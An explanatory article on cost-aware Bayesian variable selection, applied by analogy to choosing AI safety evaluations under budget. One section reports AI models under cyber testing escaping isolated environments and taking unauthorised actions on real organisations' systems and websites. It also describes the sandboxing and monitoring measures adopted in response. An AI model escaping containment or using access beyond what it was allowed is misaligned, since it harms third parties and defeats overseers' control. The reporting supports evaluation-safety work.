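# Choosing AI safety evaluations under a budget with cost-aware Bayesian variable selection

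## What does an auditor buy, and what does it cost?

Cost-aware Bayesian variable selection is a family of statistical methods for deciding which measurements are worth collecting, given how well they forecast an outcome and what each one costs. Statisticians developed these methods mainly on hospital records. Auditing a hospital's care directly is expensive. It is cheaper to compare the number of patients who die with the number expected from how sick they were on arrival, but this requires a list of sickness indicators that forecast death well and that staff can collect at low cost.

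People who audit frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, face a similar choice. They may work for a government institute, an independent firm or the developer itself. In each case, they have a list of tests they could run on a new model, a budget and a deadline, and they must advise whether the developer should release the model. Auditors can rarely run every test. Even twenty candidate tests allow 1,048,576 different selections, and many of the tests would give partly overlapping results.

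A "test" here means anything an auditor could pay to run on a model, from an automated quiz to a trial with human volunteers. Its "price" includes the money, staff time, calendar time and risk involved in running it once.

### The kinds of test

The cheapest kind of evaluation is the question-and-answer benchmark, a fixed set of questions with a marking scheme. Software does most of the marking. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has language models grade the answers against rubrics that domain experts write, and calibrates those graders against human scores, according to its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. The usual reference for price is HELM, a broad benchmark that Stanford researchers released in 2022. Running one commercial model through its 42 scenarios cost between $85 and $10,926 in usage fees, according to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming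 the new compute bottleneck* (2026). Those prices are old, and much of the spending added little, since later researchers got nearly the same ranking of models with a hundredth of the computing.

An agent task suite costs more. The model gets tools and a job with many steps, such as repairing software or finding something on a series of websites. Each attempt at a job counts as one run. UK AISI makes heavy use of "capture the flag" tasks, in which the model must find data hidden in a target computer system. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor et al., 2026) gives the fullest public account of what such suites cost. Testing 9 models on 9 benchmarks took 21,730 runs and cost about $40,000, or a little under two dollars a run.

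That average is not much use for planning. Hugging Face collected prices for single evaluations in April 2026, and they differ by orders of magnitude, often within one benchmark:

| Test | What one evaluation covers | Price |
|---|---|---|
| TAU-bench Airline | One agent on a set of customer-service tasks | $0.31 to $180 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | One agent on 50 software problems | $4 to $1,600 |
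| GAIA | One agent on general assistant tasks | $7.80 to $2,829 |
| MLE-bench | One agent, one attempt at each of 75 machine-learning competitions | about $5,500 |
| PaperBench | One agent replicating 20 research papers | about $9,500 |
| Holistic Agent Leaderboard | 9 models on 9 benchmarks, one pass | about $40,000 |

Part of the spread comes from what developers charge for their models, and part comes from the scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and manages its steps. One comparison found a 33-fold difference in cost between agent configurations on identical tasks. More expensive set-ups don't reliably do better. On a web-browsing benchmark, one agent reached 40% accuracy for $1,577 and another reached 42% for $171. Auditors can therefore partly choose what an agent test costs. But a safety auditor wants to know the most a model can do, and a cheaper scaffold that gets less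 out of the model will make it look safer than it is.

An auditor may also have to pay for repeated runs, because agents are erratic and a single run can make them look much better than they are. On one benchmark, the success rate fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when the agent had to succeed on all eight of eight runs. Hugging Face estimates the cost of the whole leaderboard at roughly $320,000 with eight repeats, and of one agent's PaperBench evaluation at more than $75,000. An auditor evaluating a single model would need only about a ninth of the leaderboard's runs, which would cost about $4,400 for one pass and $35,600 for eight. The newest models tend to be among the most expensive, so the actual cost would probably be higher.

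For the other kinds of test, monetary cost is a poorer measure of what the auditor needs. An interpretability probe is typically a small classifier trained to recognise a state, such as the model asserting something it represents as false, from the model's internal activity instead of its answers. A probe needs little computing, but somebody must construct labelled examples of the behaviour, and the auditor needs access to the model's internals. An auditor who can only send the model text and read its replies cannot run a probe, whatever the budget.

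Expert red-teaming means paying specialists to try to get something harmful out of the model. At UK AISI, the experts either work through the defined steps of a scenario, such as a particular crime, or start from a broad goal, like making a lot of money, and see how far the model can take it. Red-teaming examines the model in depth, but the effort involved limits it to fewer areas than automated tests can cover. The experts also usually try each scenario only once, so an auditor can't tell how much the result would vary on a second attempt.

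The most demanding kind is the human uplift trial. Researchers give some people the AI model and others existing tools such as internet search, then compare how well the groups do on a harmless task related to the harm in question. Of the five kinds, this comes closest to measuring whether the model would help someone do damage they could not otherwise do, which is what a release decision depends on. These trials are slow, and UK AISI considers it impractical to run them for every domain of concern.

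UK AISI expects a light round of automated tests to take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. A standard round, with manual work and some red-teaming, takes one to two weeks for the tests alone. Full red-teaming, possibly with an uplift trial, can take several weeks, and the institute uses it only when something in the quicker rounds looks worrying.

### Building a test and running it

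The dollar figures so far are for running tests that already exist. Building a new test can cost far more. Chris Canal, who heads the evaluation company EquiStamp, gave an example in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. A client had asked for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, in which models would have to find and exploit serious software flaws that nobody has published. Canal said that to do this responsibly, the company would have to buy information about such flaws on the open market for $50,000 to $100,000 each, competing with the Russian and North Korean governments. Twenty flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million, not including the cost of running the test.

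Expert labour is the other large cost. PaperBench uses marking trees with 8,316 criteria. For RE-Bench, a suite of research-engineering tasks, the evaluation group METR collected 71 attempts by human experts as a baseline for the models. One pass through RE-Bench costs an auditor $140 to $840 in computing, not counting any of this expert labour.

If a test costs B to build and r to run, and auditors use it n times, its full cost per use is B/n + r. A benchmark that costs $1.5 million to build and $5,000 to run therefore costs $20,000 per use if it is used a hundred times, but $505,000 per use if it is used three times. And n may well be small, because benchmarks become less informative over time. Axios reports that many frontier models already score highly on routine cyber tests, and Amin Karbasi, Cisco's chief AI scientist, suspects that if every model scores 95% on a benchmark, the developers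 may be training on it.

Which costs matter depends on who is choosing. An auditor choosing among existing tests needs to count only r, because the money to build them has already been spent. A foundation or government deciding which tests should exist also has to count B, and might sensibly rank the tests differently.

### Days, experts and access

Several testers told Axios in July 2026 that developers were giving them far less time with new models before release, in some cases days instead of weeks. They also said they shared a single, rate-limited connection to the model with other testing groups and soon hit the usage cap. More money does not fix either problem. Kapoor and colleagues cut evaluation time from weeks to hours by spreading runs over hundreds of virtual machines, but extra machines do not speed up testing when the developer's connection is the bottleneck.

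One model's share of the leaderboard exercise is about 2,400 runs. If the connection allowed 500 runs a day (an invented figure), one pass would take about five days and eight repeats would take more than five weeks. The auditor might have the $35,600 and still lack the time to spend it. An uplift trial lasting several weeks would be impossible. An auditor therefore works under several limits at once, and the tightest may be days or queries rather than dollars.

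An auditor also needs access to the model, which depends on the developer's consent. Lawrence Chan, formerly a researcher at METR, told Axios that companies let outsiders test private models voluntarily, which gives testers an interest in staying on good terms with them. Until recently, outside tests often took place on the final version of a model, shortly before release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Apollo, a company that tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues that this is too late to catch problems that start during training or the developer's internal use.

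Alternatively, evaluators can work inside the company. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six of its staff would work within OpenAI for four months, or two person-years in total. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in this first phase. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements but argued that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. In early December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Apollo said OpenAI had narrowed the pilot and that this might prevent a definite finding. This complicates assigning one price and one value to each test, because the evaluators commit the same two person-years however much the developer's terms allow them to learn.

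### The risk of the test itself

A test can also harm people who have nothing to do with it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models under evaluation had got out of an isolated test environment and into the working systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems belonging to three organisations. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day the review began.

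Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth incident, from January, which the first review had missed. A much wider search of roughly 481 million transcripts found no others as severe. The problem had also occurred in UK AISI's own testing. In 9 of 43 runs, Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed further actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. The company judged the impact minimal. It still cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

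These figures do not give a standard risk per run that an auditor could add to the bill. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, whereas 9 in 43 is more than one in five. The set-ups also differed in ways that matter. UK AISI had deliberately switched internet access on, while in the cases from Anthropic's July review a misconfiguration had left it open and the model had been told that it had none. Risk depends on the test design, so an auditor would have to estimate it for each one, mostly from very few incidents.

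Safer testing also takes staff hours that no published price per run includes. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic now asks outside groups that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to run cyber tests in a hardened, isolated environment, without internet access by default, and to verify the isolation before every evaluation. Before testing, they should also have the model try to escape the environment under close human supervision, and check that the task is solvable, since agents facing an impossible task tend to look for workarounds. During the test, a monitor must watch the model's activity and be able to end the run.

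Cutting the internet connection may also make a test worse at predicting how a model will behave after release, if people will use that model online. Anthropic has called for a wider discussion of how to weigh this loss of realism against the danger of testing with a connection.

### The statistical vocabulary

A predictor is a measured quantity used to forecast something else, called the outcome. In a hospital, blood pressure on arrival might be a predictor, and death within 30 days might be the outcome.

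Logistic regression is the standard way to link predictors to an outcome that either happens or does not. It gives each predictor a weight, adds up the weighted values and turns the sum into a probability p:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

The x's are the predictors and the b's are coefficients. A computer chooses the coefficients that make the deaths and survivals in the records as probable as possible. The quantity p/(1 − p) is the odds. Suppose b₀ is −3 and the only predictor is whether the patient arrived in a coma, with a coefficient of 1.5. Then the chance of dying is 5% for a patient who did not arrive in a coma and 18% for one who did.

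The prior is the probability one gives a hypothesis before seeing evidence, and the posterior is the probability afterwards. Say an auditor thinks there is a 1% chance that a model has a dangerous tendency. A test flags 80% of models that have the tendency and 10% of those that do not, and it flags this one. Among 10,000 such models, 100 would have the tendency, and the test would flag 80 of them along with 990 of the 9,900 without it. The posterior is therefore 80 out of 1,070, or about 7.5%.

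The Bayes factor measures how strongly evidence favours one hypothesis over another. It is the probability of the evidence under the first divided by its probability under the second, here 0.80/0.10 = 8. Multiplying the prior odds by the Bayes factor gives the posterior odds, so 1 to 99 becomes 8 to 99, which is the same 7.5%. In variable selection the hypotheses are regressions, such as one with blood pressure as a predictor and one without. The Bayes factor then compares how probable each regression makes the recorded data, averaged over plausible values of its coefficients. A regression with more coefficients spreads its probability over more possible data sets, so adding a predictor lowers this average probability unless the forecast improves enough to compensate.

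Correlation describes how closely two quantities move together in a straight line. It runs from −1 through 0, for no linear relation, to 1, for perfect agreement. R-squared is the share of the variation in an outcome that a set of predictors accounts for. With one predictor in an ordinary linear regression it equals the correlation squared, so a correlation of 0.5 gives an R-squared of 0.25. (For yes-or-no outcomes statisticians use close relatives of it.)

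With two predictors, the value of adding the second depends heavily on its correlation with the first. Suppose each has a correlation of 0.5 with the outcome, so either one alone has an R-squared of 0.25. If they are uncorrelated with each other, the pair has an R-squared of 0.50. If their correlation with each other is 0.9, the pair reaches only 0.26. An auditor who already has the first predictor would then gain only 0.01 in R-squared from the second, even though it costs as much to collect.

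### From patients to models

In the analogy, an AI model takes the place of the patient, a test result corresponds to a sickness indicator, the price of the test to the staff time needed to collect the indicator, and harmful behaviour after release to death within 30 days. UK AISI already relies on a similar idea. It intends its automated tests to correlate with the results of red-teaming and uplift trials, and it lists as an open scientific question how far the results of a cheaper round of testing can stand in for those of a more expensive one. If test results do work as predictors, auditors could choose tests with the methods used to choose indicators for hospitals. But a hospital study can draw on thousands of patients, with enough deaths to fit a regression, while an auditor has only a small number of frontier models to learn from and an outcome that has rarely or never occurred.

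## How can accuracy and price be put on one scale?

Forecasting error and staff time are measured in different units, so trading one for the other requires deciding how much staff time a given reduction in error is worth. In 1968 the British statistician Dennis Lindley proposed adding the price of the predictors to the expected squared error of the forecast and choosing the set of predictors with the lowest sum. This method, called cost-benefit selection, is less common than benefit-only selection, which chooses predictors by accuracy as if all had the same price.

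### Lindley's rule

For a set S of predictors, the quantity to minimise is

L(S) = E[(Y − ŷ(S))²] + c(S)

Y is the outcome in a future case, ŷ(S) is the best forecast of Y from the predictors in S, and E is the average over everything still uncertain. The last term, c(S), is the price of collecting S for that one case. In *Economic variable selection*, Miyawaki and MacEachern (2019) include the fee for a customer's credit history, the wait for a laboratory result and computing time in this price. The price depends on which predictors are in S, but not on their values.

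The user also needs an exchange rate to convert squared error into dollars. Kadane and Dickey (1980), in *Bayesian Decision Theory and the Simplification of Models*, allow for one by multiplying the accuracy term by a constant. Suppose the outcome has a variance of 1 and each unit of squared error costs $100. A predictor that has a correlation of 0.5 with the outcome cuts the expected squared error from 1 to 0.75, so it is worth $25 per case. A second predictor with the same correlation is worth another $25 if it is uncorrelated with the first, but only about $1.30 if the two have a correlation of 0.9. At a price of $5, the second predictor is worth buying under the rule only if it is uncorrelated with the first.

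Lindley's rule therefore accounts for redundancy without any special adjustment. Kadane and Dickey show why by splitting the expected squared error into the variation that no predictor explains, the uncertainty about the coefficients, and the loss from leaving predictors out. That loss depends only on the part of the omitted predictors that cannot be predicted from the purchased ones. If an omitted predictor can be predicted almost perfectly from the purchased ones, leaving it out adds almost nothing to the expected error.

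The rule also differs from a significance test, which checks whether a predictor has any effect. With enough data, almost any predictor passes. One that raises R-squared by 0.001 would usually pass the standard 5% test with 10,000 cases, although at the exchange rate above it is worth only 10 cents per case. More data would make that estimate more certain but wouldn't make the predictor worth more. In Kadane and Dickey's version, the improvement in fit required of a predictor, summed over the sample, grows in proportion to the sample size. They conclude that someone can sensibly prefer a simple model while knowing it is false.

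By the same reasoning, there is no reason to leave out a free predictor if one can use it in the best way. Miyawaki and MacEachern's examples suggest that this condition matters. They estimated forecasting error by cross-validation, fitting regressions on nine-tenths of the data and testing them on the other tenth, in rotation. With every predictor free, the best forecast of ozone levels near Los Angeles used six of ten candidates. The best forecast of how diabetes would progress in 442 patients used three of ten, and using all ten did not work well. The lowest error among 1,024 possible sets is partly luck, but weak predictors with badly estimated coefficients can also harm a forecast. This risk would be especially high for an auditor, who has few past AI models to learn from, so even a free test could make the forecast worse.

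Predictors can share a cost, so the price of a set need not be the sum of their separate prices. Six of the ten diabetes predictors came from a blood test, so Miyawaki and MacEachern charged a single fee for using one or more of those six and nothing for the other four. When the blood test was free, the best set was body mass index and two blood-test measures. As the fee rose, blood pressure, which doesn't require a blood test, replaced those two measures. AI evaluations can share costs in the same way, for example when several run in one secure environment that must be built first.

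The same authors used the rule to decide when to buy. In their wage data, which cover 15 years, an employer could pay for a measure of workers' ability at the start of any year. If the measure was free, the employer did best to get it sometime in the first four years. At higher prices, it was better to wait longer or never buy.

*The choice of variables in multivariate regression* (Brown, Fearn and Vannucci, 1999) extended the rule to several outcomes at once. Its example came from near-infrared spectroscopy, which infers what a sample contains from how it responds to light at many wavelengths. There were 300 candidate predictors but only 39 observations, and forecasting the outcomes together worked better than running a separate regression for each. The standard prior implies that enough predictors would make the forecast perfect, which would be hard to defend for AI models. The paper's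 prior instead included some error that no number of predictors could remove.

Brown, Vannucci and Fearn (2002) adapted the approach to Bayesian model averaging, which combines the forecasts of many regressions, weighted by their posterior probabilities. Averaging is steadier than relying on one regression, but it normally requires very many predictors. Their version had a similar error with far fewer. Hahn and Carvalho's *Decoupling shrinkage and selection in Bayesian linear models* (2014) uses a simpler rule related to Lindley's. It adds a penalty on the number of predictors to the squared prediction error, which treats all predictors as equally expensive.

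### The hospital data

The most fully documented use of cost-benefit selection had a yes-or-no outcome, death within 30 days of hospital admission, and led to a specific decision. Fouskakis, Ntzoufras and Draper (2009) explain in *Bayesian Variable Selection Using Cost-Adjusted BIC* that experts usually regard a direct audit of what doctors and nurses did as the most informative part of an evaluation of care. A cheaper method is to compare actual with expected deaths. Researchers sample hospitals and patients, look up the deaths in central databases, and extract signs of sickness on admission from the medical records.

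Regulators could then use the comparison to decide which hospitals should get detailed audits, which cost about $5,000 each. The sickness scale was a screening tool, so its value depended on how well it directed those audits. It could work only for diseases where good care changes the outcome, such as pneumonia and heart attacks. End-stage kidney disease was unsuitable because patients died fairly quickly whatever care they received.

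The data came from a study of 16,758 elderly patients by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Its pneumonia sample contained 2,532 people hospitalized between 1980 and 1986, of whom 16% died within 30 days. Staff had recorded 83 sickness indicators from each patient's medical chart, and each indicator took between 30 seconds and 10 minutes to record.

RAND's researchers reduced the 83 indicators to a scale of 14 using backward selection, which starts with every predictor and removes the least useful ones step by step. This benefit-only selection ignored how long each indicator took to collect. Of the 14, the total APACHE II score, a general measure of how ill a patient is, took the longest to collect, at 10 minutes. Fouskakis and colleagues object that money spent on unnecessary indicators could have paid for a larger sample of patients or hospitals.

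### From a $5,000 audit to a payoff per patient

Applying cost-benefit selection to these data requires assigning a loss to a wrong forecast of death. In *Comparing Stochastic Optimization Methods for Variable Selection in Binary Outcome Prediction*, Fouskakis and Draper (2008) replaced squared error with a payoff table, which assigns a gain or loss to each combination of forecast and outcome. In *Bayesian Decision Theory in Biostatistics*, Draper (2009) explains how they arrived at the numbers.

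They first chose the signs of the payoffs and ranked them by size. Correct forecasts should earn a reward, and wrong ones should incur a larger penalty. Correctly forecasting a death should earn more than correctly forecasting a survival, because predicting that every patient would live would be right 84% of the time. Missing a death should carry a larger penalty than a false alarm, because calling a bad hospital good is arguably worse than calling a good one bad.

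The table's dollar scale is based on the cost of an unnecessary audit. Health experts in the United States and Britain estimated that a detailed audit cost about $5,000 per hospital, in late-1980s dollars. In RAND's data, American hospitals averaged 71.8 pneumonia patients a year. Dividing $5,000 by 71.8 gives $69.6 per patient, which became the penalty for predicting a death that did not happen.

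The experts then judged how large the other payoffs should be relative to this one. When their answers were averaged and expressed as powers of two, the penalty for a missed death was twice as large, the reward for a correctly forecast death was half as large, and the reward for a correctly forecast survival was one-eighth as large. The table below adds invented results for 100 patients, 16 of whom died.

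| Forecast | What happened | Payoff | Patients (invented) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival | Death | −$139.2 | 7 | −$974.4 |
| Death | Survival | −$69.6 | 8 | −$556.8 |
| Death | Death | $34.8 | 9 | $313.2 |
| Survival | Survival | $8.7 | 76 | $661.2 |
| | | | 100 | −$556.8 |

The weakest step is the one from hospitals to patients, and Draper calls the correspondence rough. He links unnecessary audits to false forecasts of death because hospitals that need no audit tend to have many patients who survive against the odds. But such patients make a hospital look good, so they would not prompt an audit. A good hospital is more likely to be audited unnecessarily when the scale underestimates how sick its patients were and so forecasts too few deaths. On that reasoning, the audit fee should be the penalty for missed deaths, and the two penalties may be swapped. Errors about individual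 patients can also cancel out within a hospital, which the table does not account for.

### Scoring a set of indicators

Fouskakis and Draper split their existing patients at random into a modelling sample and a validation sample to estimate how well each set of indicators would perform on future patients. For a given set, they fitted a logistic regression to the modelling sample and used it to calculate a probability of death for each patient in the validation sample.

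The payoff table requires a yes-or-no forecast, which suited the purpose because a regulator's decision to audit a hospital is also yes-or-no. They therefore chose a cutoff and forecast death for every patient whose predicted probability of death was above it. They tried every cutoff from 0.01 to 0.99 in steps of 0.01 and kept the one that gave the most accurate forecasts. If the predicted probabilities are accurate, these payoffs make it worth forecasting death once the probability exceeds about 31%.

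Next they counted how many patients fell into each cell of the table, multiplied the counts by the payoffs, and subtracted the price of collecting the indicators for everyone in the validation sample:

U(S) = (sum of payoff × count over the four cells) − n × (sum of the prices of the indicators in S)

where n is the number of patients in the validation sample. A single split could favour one set of indicators by luck, so they averaged this score over many random splits and looked for the set with the highest average.

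In the invented results, the forecasts lose $556.8 over 100 patients, or $5.57 per patient. If the indicators behind them cost $1.83 per patient, the score is −$7.40. Suppose collecting all 14 indicators, at $10.66 per patient, would catch one more death and change nothing else. The payoffs would improve by $1.74 per patient, but the price would rise by $8.83, so the score would fall to −$14.49. That is only slightly better than the −$14.96 from collecting nothing and forecasting that everyone survives. To justify their price, the ten extra indicators would have to catch at least six of the seven missed deaths.

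### Which indicators were worth their price

With 14 indicators there are 16,384 possible sets, few enough for Fouskakis and Draper to score every one. The five best sets were minor variations on one another and contained between four and six indicators. Draper reports that the best sets saved almost $8 per patient compared with the full scale. His price list shows which indicators they kept:

| Indicator | Price per patient | Correlation with death | Place in the 20 best sets |
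|---|---|---|---|
| Systolic blood pressure score | $0.17 | 0.29 | In the best set |
| Shortness of breath | $0.33 | 0.13 | In the best set |
| Blood urea nitrogen | $0.50 | 0.32 | In the best set |
| APACHE II coma score | $0.83 | 0.35 | In the best set |
| Temperature | $0.17 | −0.16 | Often included |
| Respiratory distress | $0.33 | 0.18 | Often included |
| Age | $0.50 | 0.17 | Often included |
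| Serum albumin | $0.50 | 0.20 | Often included |
| Prior respiratory failure | $0.67 | 0.08 | Never included |
| Recently hospitalised | $0.67 | 0.14 | Never included |
| Chest X-ray heart failure score | $0.83 | 0.10 | Never included |
| Ambulatory score | $0.83 | 0.22 | Never included |
| Septic complications | $1.00 | 0.06 | Never included |
| Total APACHE II score | $3.33 | 0.39 | Never included |

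The total APACHE II score had the highest correlation with death of all 14 indicators, but it was in none of the 20 best sets. It cost four times as much as the coma score, one of its components, which had nearly as high a correlation. Shortness of breath was in the best set although its correlation was only 0.13. An auditor who ranked tests by how well each one predicts harm on its own could therefore choose a poor set, even if the prices were listed beside the rankings.

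The six indicators that never appeared in the 20 best sets account for $7.33 of the full scale's $10.66 cost. Dropping indicators reduced accuracy. Deviance, a standard measure of fit, is minus twice a fitted model's log-likelihood, and lower values mean a better fit. In figures from Fouskakis and colleagues, the best four-indicator model had a deviance of 1,726, about 9% above the RAND scale's 1,587. The smaller model cost about a sixth as much per patient.

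The researchers also searched among all 83 indicators. These form about 10²⁵ possible sets, too many to score, so they used search methods that explore promising sets but may miss the best one. The best set they found had seven indicators and took 6.5 minutes per patient, against 5.5 minutes for the best four from the RAND scale. It also fit better, with a deviance of 1,693. Three of the seven indicators were not on the RAND scale, including the patient's breathing rate on the first day, which took 30 seconds to collect. A shortlist chosen only for benefit can therefore leave out predictors that are quick to collect and would have been worth including.

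### Predictors left unbought

Suppose a hospital collects the coma score but not the total APACHE II score. The RAND data contain both, so an analyst could use them to estimate each new patient's total score from the coma score and include that estimate in the forecast. Miyawaki and MacEachern call this the extended approach. Under their restricted approach, the analyst models the outcome using only the predictors the hospital collects.

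Both approaches use Bayesian model averaging. With k predictors purchased out of p candidates, the restricted approach averages over 2ᵏ regressions and the extended approach over 2ᵖ. For four predictors out of 14, that is 16 regressions against 16,384. When a regression includes an unpurchased predictor, the extended approach averages over that predictor's possible values given the purchased ones, in effect treating it as missing data in every new case.

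If an analyst's prior expresses what they really believe, the extended approach is better in principle. It uses all their beliefs about how the predictors relate to each other, and no other method has a lower expected loss given those beliefs. But most analysts do not work out their beliefs in such detail. They use rule-based priors, which follow a general rule such as giving every regression the same probability. Many of these priors are improper, meaning that their total probability is infinite instead of 1. An improper prior may provide no usable distribution for a predictor that nobody has measured, and the extended approach cannot start without one.

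Miyawaki and MacEachern have another objection that applies even to a carefully chosen prior. An analyst who stops buying a predictor also stops collecting the data that would show whether their beliefs about it are still right. New cases don't reduce that uncertainty, however many arrive, and changes in technology or law can alter how the predictor relates to the other variables without the analyst noticing. For these reasons, they prefer the restricted approach when the prior comes from a rule. They accept that the extended approach can give accurate forecasts at a lower price where a sound scientific theory links the predictors.

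This second objection seems more important for AI audits. If a cheap benchmark closely tracked expert red-teaming results in past models, an auditor might use it to estimate the red-teaming result for a new model. But a new training method could break that relation, and an auditor who had given up red-teaming to save money would have no new red-teaming results to show the change. The relation between the benchmark and actual harm can also change under the restricted approach, but that approach relies on fewer relations that the auditor has stopped checking.

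The choice between the approaches does not always affect the forecast. Kadane and Dickey show this for ordinary linear regression with a prior that expresses ignorance. An analyst who learns from all the predictors but must forecast without some of them makes the same forecast as one who assumes those predictors have no effect. The two analysts report different expected errors, however, so they may still disagree about which predictors are worth buying.

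### Whose payoffs?

The main objection to the payoff table is that it represents one point of view. Patients, doctors, hospitals, citizen watchdog groups, and state and federal regulators all have a stake in hospital quality, and Fouskakis and colleagues doubt that a single set of payoffs could capture what they all want. Draper adds that the experts' judgements were complicated to obtain, and cites research going back to the economist Kenneth Arrow on how hard it is to apply this kind of decision theory to groups whose members disagree.

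In reply, Draper points to a sensitivity analysis that he and Fouskakis published in 2000. They changed the payoffs in ways they considered reasonable, and the findings were broadly stable. This is reassuring about the experts' exact ratios, but less so about disagreements between groups, since a patient's idea of a reasonable payoff may be far from a regulator's. The $5,000 covers only the cost of an audit, and the penalty for a missed death is a multiple of it. Patients who might die in a bad hospital that escaped an audit would probably choose a much larger penalty.

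In the invented example, if a missed death cost ten times as much, $1,392, catching one more death per hundred patients would be worth $14.27 per patient. The ten extra indicators would then need to catch only one extra death to be worth their price, rather than more than five. Multiplying all four payoffs by ten would have a similar effect. The ranking of forecasts by accuracy would stay the same, but the price of the indicators would matter only a tenth as much, and the method would move towards benefit-only selection.

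Stakeholders in an AI audit would disagree at least as much. A developer loses revenue when a false alarm delays a release, while much of the harm from a dangerous model that passed its tests would fall on other people. If each side filled in its own payoff table, they could disagree about which tests are worth running even if they agreed on every price and probability. Fouskakis, Ntzoufras and Draper cite the difficulty of agreeing on payoffs as a reason to use their cost-adjusted BIC, which needs no payoff table because it builds the prices into the prior.

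## Can the price be built into the prior instead?

Cost-adjusted BIC is a modified version of the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a standard score for comparing regressions in which lower is better. The BIC of a regression is its deviance plus a penalty of log n for each predictor, where n is the number of cases and log is the natural logarithm. The RAND pneumonia data cover 2,532 patients, so log n is 7.84, and an extra sickness indicator improves the BIC only if it lowers the deviance by more than 7.84. This threshold is the same whether the indicator takes 30 seconds or 10 minutes to collect. Fouskakis and colleagues changed the prior so that the penalty depends on the indicator's price.

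### Five requirements and one prior

BIC approximates a Bayesian comparison of regressions. On a logarithmic scale, multiplying the prior odds by the Bayes factor becomes a sum:

−2 log(posterior odds) = −2 log(Bayes factor) − 2 log(prior odds)

The difference in BIC between the two regressions approximates the first term on the right. The second term is zero if every regression has the same prior probability, which is the usual choice. Under any other prior, it acts as an extra penalty. A statistician can therefore choose the extra penalty on an expensive predictor and then work out which prior produces it.

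Fouskakis and colleagues set five requirements:

1. Changing the units of price, from minutes to dollars or from dollars to euros, changes nothing.
2. A predictor at some baseline price c₀ carries no extra penalty.
3. A predictor that costs κ times the baseline carries an extra penalty equal to the BIC penalty for κ − 1 baseline predictors.
4. No predictor carries a negative extra penalty.
5. If all prices are equal, every regression has the same prior probability.

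The third requirement does most of the work. It sets the extra penalty for including predictor j, with price c_j, at (c_j/c₀ − 1) log n. Since the extra penalty is minus twice the logarithm of the prior odds, those odds must be

prior odds of including j = exp[−½ (c_j/c₀ − 1) log n]

This expression contains only a ratio of prices, so the units do not matter. The fourth requirement means that c₀ cannot be higher than the lowest price, or the cheapest predictors would get a bonus. The fifth means that it cannot be lower, or equally priced predictors would all carry an extra penalty. So c₀ is the lowest price, and Fouskakis and colleagues prove that no other prior meets all five requirements. With 2,532 patients, a predictor at twice the lowest price has prior odds of inclusion of about 1 to 50.

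Adding the extra penalties to the ordinary ones gives the score for a set of predictors S with total price c(S):

score(S) = deviance(S) + (c(S)/c₀) log n

If all the predictors cost the same, c(S)/c₀ is the number of predictors, and the score is ordinary BIC. A predictor that costs twice as much as the cheapest one counts as two.

The proof is only as persuasive as the third requirement. That requirement makes the penalty proportional to price, which is reasonable, and Lindley's rule does the same. But it also sets the penalty at log n points of deviance for every c₀ spent, and the argument doesn't connect that rate to the value of an accurate forecast.

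### What changed in the hospital data

The quickest indicators to collect in the RAND data took half a minute, so every half-minute of staff time added 7.84 to the model's score. The coma score took 2.5 minutes, so it had to lower the deviance by 39 to be worth including. The total APACHE II score took 10 minutes and had to lower the deviance by 157.

Fouskakis and colleagues searched among all 83 indicators with a random walk that adds or drops one indicator at a time and visits each regression in proportion to its posterior probability. They used the visits to estimate each indicator's inclusion probability, which is the total posterior probability of the regressions that contain it. They then dropped every indicator below 0.30 and ran the walk again on the rest. The shortlist was nearly the same when they used a second search algorithm, or when they started from no indicators instead of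 all 83.

They ran the search first with all prices equal and then with the real prices. The table compares the best regression from each search with the best set that Fouskakis and Draper had found using their payoff table.

| | Benefit-only | Cost-adjusted BIC | Payoff table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per patient (minutes) | 22.5 | 7.5 | 6.5 |
| Predictors | 13 | 10 | 7 |
| Median deviance | 1,564.5 | 1,644.8 | 1,693 |
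| Cross-validated log score | −0.312 | −0.327 | −0.336 |

The deviance row gives a median because uncertainty in the coefficients means each regression has a range of plausible deviances. The log score is the average log probability that the regression assigned to each patient's actual outcome when that patient was left out of the fitting. A score of −0.312 corresponds to a typical probability of 73.2%, and −0.327 to 72.1%.

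Fouskakis and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as about 5% on either measure. This slightly understates the loss, because even a forecast that uses no indicators gets a decent score. Giving every patient the average 16% chance of dying would produce a log score of about −0.44. Relative to that baseline, the cheap regression is still a very good bargain, keeping about 88% of the expensive one's improvement for a third of the price.

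The prices reversed the ranking of the two regressions. At their lowest plausible deviances, the expensive regression scores 1,655 and the cheap one 1,714 under ordinary BIC, but under cost-adjusted BIC the expensive one scores 1,906 and the cheap one 1,753.

Much of the saving came from substitutes that were quicker to collect. The coma score's inclusion probability fell from 1.00 in the benefit-only search to below 0.30 once the search accounted for collection time. A yes-or-no record of whether the patient was confused on the first day, which takes half a minute, rose from below 0.30 to 0.95. A one-minute score based on breathing rate fell from 0.95 to 0.32, while the breathing rate itself, which takes half a minute, rose to 0.81. A combined score for the patient's illnesses, which takes 7.5 minutes, dropped out without any obvious replacement.

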